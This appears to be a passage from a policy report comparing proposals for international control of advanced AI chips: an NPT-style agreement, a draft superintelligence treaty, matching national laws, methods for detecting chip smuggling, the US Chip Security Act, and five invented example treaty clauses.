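*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a stricter agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would supply large numbers of state-of-the-art AI chips only to countries that regulate advanced AI development to an agreed standard. A new international agency would monitor whether countries met that standard. The controls would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

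Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry.
2. Companies keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip goes missing, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as location checks.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part.

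The registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The penalty in the last phase has some deterrent effect because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, so a country cannot protect itself for long by stockpiling.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, and that countries such as the United Arab Emirates might resent the division between countries allowed to have chips and the rest. He also expects tension with China. In 2024 he replied that existing controls cut China off from advanced chips entirely, while his agreement offered a way to regain access. That argument is weaker now that the United States permits H200 sales, because China would have to accept foreign monitoring to get chips, some of which it can already buy.

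Withholding chips also works better as a penalty against importers than against suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has no other good source of advanced chips, but partners that withheld chips from the Netherlands would risk their own supply of chipmaking machines from ASML.

### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It contains a full draft agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI, including chip controls. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival.

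The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips. Governments would give at least 14 days' notice of a transfer so that inspectors could watch it. Each country would register its chip clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The rules would cover any cluster with a capacity above 16 H100s, so in a building with 125 servers, the third server would be enough to bring it under the rules. That limit is about 253,000 in total processing performance (TPP), compared with 12 million in the US rule of November 2026.

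Under the draft, chip sales to members would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders would carry a presumption of denial. If China joined, the sale of the 125 servers to the Chinese operator would normally go ahead, as long as they went to a monitored site. A sale to Norway would normally be denied unless Norway had joined too. The draft would control how countries use chips, whereas the AI pledges are meant to keep technology from hostile actors.

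The draft handles vetoes better than the Wassenaar Arrangement, where a single objection keeps an item uncontrolled. Under the draft, members could transfer chipmaking equipment only if the United States and China both agreed, so an objection from either would stop the transfer.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. A government that would not promise to refuse even one buyer is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

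### Matching national laws

Governments could also pass similar laws without a treaty. Wolf and Weinstein recommended this as a first step, starting with common standards for the legal powers and staff that each licensing authority needs.

The United States already encourages other countries to pass matching laws by exempting those that adopt equivalent controls. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would add pressure. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. That bill could reassure partners more than another declaration would, because it would make it harder for a president to approve sales that those partners had given up.

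Matching national laws bind exporters immediately, and companies that break them face penalties. But each legislature can repeal its own law, and countries with similar laws can still make different decisions, as Japan and the United States did on chipmaking tools in 2023.

| | Supplier regime | Secure Chips Agreement | 2025 draft agreement | Matching laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Allied suppliers | Supplier states, then countries that meet the standard | United States and China, then as many others as possible | Any country that passes the law |
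| Controlled items | An agreed list of advanced technologies | The best AI chips and the equipment to make them | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and, for outsiders, other advanced chips | Each country's control list |
| Licence rule | National decision after notice to members | No large supplies to countries below the standard | Approval presumed for chips sold to members, denial for outsiders | National decision |
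| Exceptions | Still to be negotiated | Ordinary chips and small quantities | Emergency transfers, reported as soon as practicable | Set by each country |
| Verification | Coordinated customs and end-user checks | Registry, audits and location checks | Registers, inspectors, cameras and intelligence | National enforcement agencies |
| Penalty | Possible limits on US software and tools | Loss of access to new chips | Sanctions and, if needed, action to disrupt AI development | Penalties for companies, and loss of US exemptions for countries |

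Matching laws are the most likely of the four because governments are already passing them. These laws would be firmer if governments also agreed to consult each other before licensing a sale, which the EU requires of its members.

### How partners could discover a breach

A partner may need to detect licences that another government granted despite its pledge, or smuggling that the other government failed to stop. The best way to detect these licences is for governments to tell each other about applications and approvals. This needs no new technology, since the exporting government already knows what it has approved.

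Smuggling is harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that physical inspections could begin immediately if countries admitted inspectors, who would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, and a simple calculation supports this view. If one server in ten is missing from a large data centre, an inspector who looks for 30 servers picked at random from the register has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9³⁰).

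A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge, and the chip signs the reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signal goes from a server in Singapore to the chip and back within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres. If someone has moved it to Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, the trip there and back takes at least 38 milliseconds, and a smuggler cannot shorten that time.

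Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's cryptographic key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere, for example by using the key to answer location checks from a computer near the trusted server. They think these checks probably need better protection against tampering. Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that mechanisms able to resist covert tampering by capable states would take another two to five years to develop. Weaker versions could be ready sooner and might be enough to stop ordinary smugglers.

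If the chips have already disappeared, investigators have to look for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how this becomes harder as the data centre gets smaller:

- At about 10,000 H100s, a site uses 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment that satellites can usually recognise.
- At 1,000 H100s, its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel.
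- At 100 H100s, everything fits in a 12-metre container.

The 125 servers contain 1,000 H100s, so satellites would probably miss them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the estimate for 10,000 H100s rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Operators could also make larger sites hard to find by hiding their equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips from the factory, because few companies make the essential parts. Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, the research group Epoch AI could link 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for. Smugglers do not necessarily have these chips, but a registry that began now would start without records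 of who owns them.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of these checks by law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH and AI Overwatch Acts. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put all three into the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

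The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. It is looser than an earlier amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025), which would have required a mechanism that permits location verification. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options. If the department chose attestations, the check would depend on companies reporting honestly about their own chips.

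Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill does not require its "periodic" audits to be random or at short notice. She is not a lawyer, but her objection is sound, because an operator that knew when inspectors were coming could borrow servers to replace missing ones, unless the inspectors checked the identity of each chip.

Industry accounts differ on whether location checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Both accounts could be true, since a check that catches careless smugglers is much easier to build than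 one that resists a foreign intelligence service.

*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require kill switches or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The bill's checks could therefore reveal a smuggled chip but would not stop it from working.

The Act would do little to reveal a broken pledge. It concerns illegally diverted chips, so a sale licensed by BIS would pass the check even if every partner had objected. To help partners discover smuggling, the results would have to reach them as well as the Commerce Department.

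### Five illustrative clauses

The clauses below are invented examples. They could go into a pledge first and into national law later, as the criteria in the EU's arms-export code did. In each test, the United States wants to license the export of the 125 servers to the Chinese operator, and some US partners object.

**A common list**

> Participants will require a licence to export any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a server containing one, to any country outside the group. They will review this figure every year and give 90 days' notice before removing an item.

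The H100 is far above this figure, so the exporter has to apply for a licence, which BIS can grant without breaking the clause. A seller can also design a chip that falls below the limit. Nvidia made the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,400 but more memory bandwidth than the H100, which made it good at running trained models. A second limit, on memory bandwidth, would cover such a chip.

**A presumption of denial**

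> Participants will refuse a licence for a listed item if the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in a country named in the annex, unless the licensing authority records specific evidence that no military or intelligence user will have access to the item.

China would have to be in the annex for the clause to apply, and the United States might resist listing it during trade talks. If China were listed, BIS would have to justify the sale in writing. BIS could decide that the conditions in its January 2026 rule, under which the operator screens its users, are enough evidence. The clause therefore makes approval harder but still possible. Because the clause applies to everything on the common list, BIS could not avoid it by reclassifying the chip, as the State Department did with drones.

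**A no-undercut rule**

> If another participant has refused a similar sale to the same buyer in the past three years, or has objected to that buyer in writing, the licensing authority will consult it and wait 30 days before granting a licence.

A rule that covered only earlier refusals would have little effect on AI chips. Most are subject to US controls wherever they are made, so a partner may never receive an application to refuse. The right to object in writing solves this problem. BIS's 90-day clock would stop during the consultation, but BIS could still approve the sale on day 31.

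The rule would work better for chipmaking tools, which several countries sell, but a government can still approve a sale before any other has refused one. CSIS recounts that when China started a chipmaking project in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it equipment while US officials were still discussing their own companies' export applications. To prevent this, partners would have needed notice of pending applications.

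**A dated contract exception**

> The presumption of denial and the no-undercut rule do not apply to firm orders signed before 1 January 2027 that state the item, quantity and delivery date. The exporting government must send the others a copy of each such order by 31 January. An amended order counts as a new one. The exception ends on 31 December 2027.

If the operator ordered the servers in February 2027, the exception does not help the United States. If it ordered them in December 2026, the United States can deliver all 125. A government that wanted more sales could warn its companies during negotiations so they could sign orders before the cutoff date. The negotiators could prevent this by choosing a cutoff date before the talks became public, though some companies would then lose contracts they had signed in good faith. The deadline for sending copies makes backdating harder, and the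 end date keeps old orders from supporting years of new trade.

**A security exception with notice and reasons**

> A participant may set aside the presumption of denial or the no-undercut rule if it considers a sale necessary for its essential security. At least 30 days before granting a licence for the sale, it will tell the other participants the buyer, item, quantity and reasons. Revenue and market share are not sufficient reasons.

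A determined government would use this clause. The United States, for example, could repeat its case for the H200 sales, which is partly about security. A 25% tariff on the chips would make the stated reasons less convincing, but the United States would still decide for itself whether they were sufficient.

The partners would at least learn of the sale a month before the United States licensed it. They could then share intelligence about the operator, offer the United States something in return for refusing the licence, or threaten to license sales of their own. To block the sale, they would need the right to reject the United States' reasons for it. CoCom's members gave each other that power over sales to the Soviet bloc, but neither AI declaration includes it.
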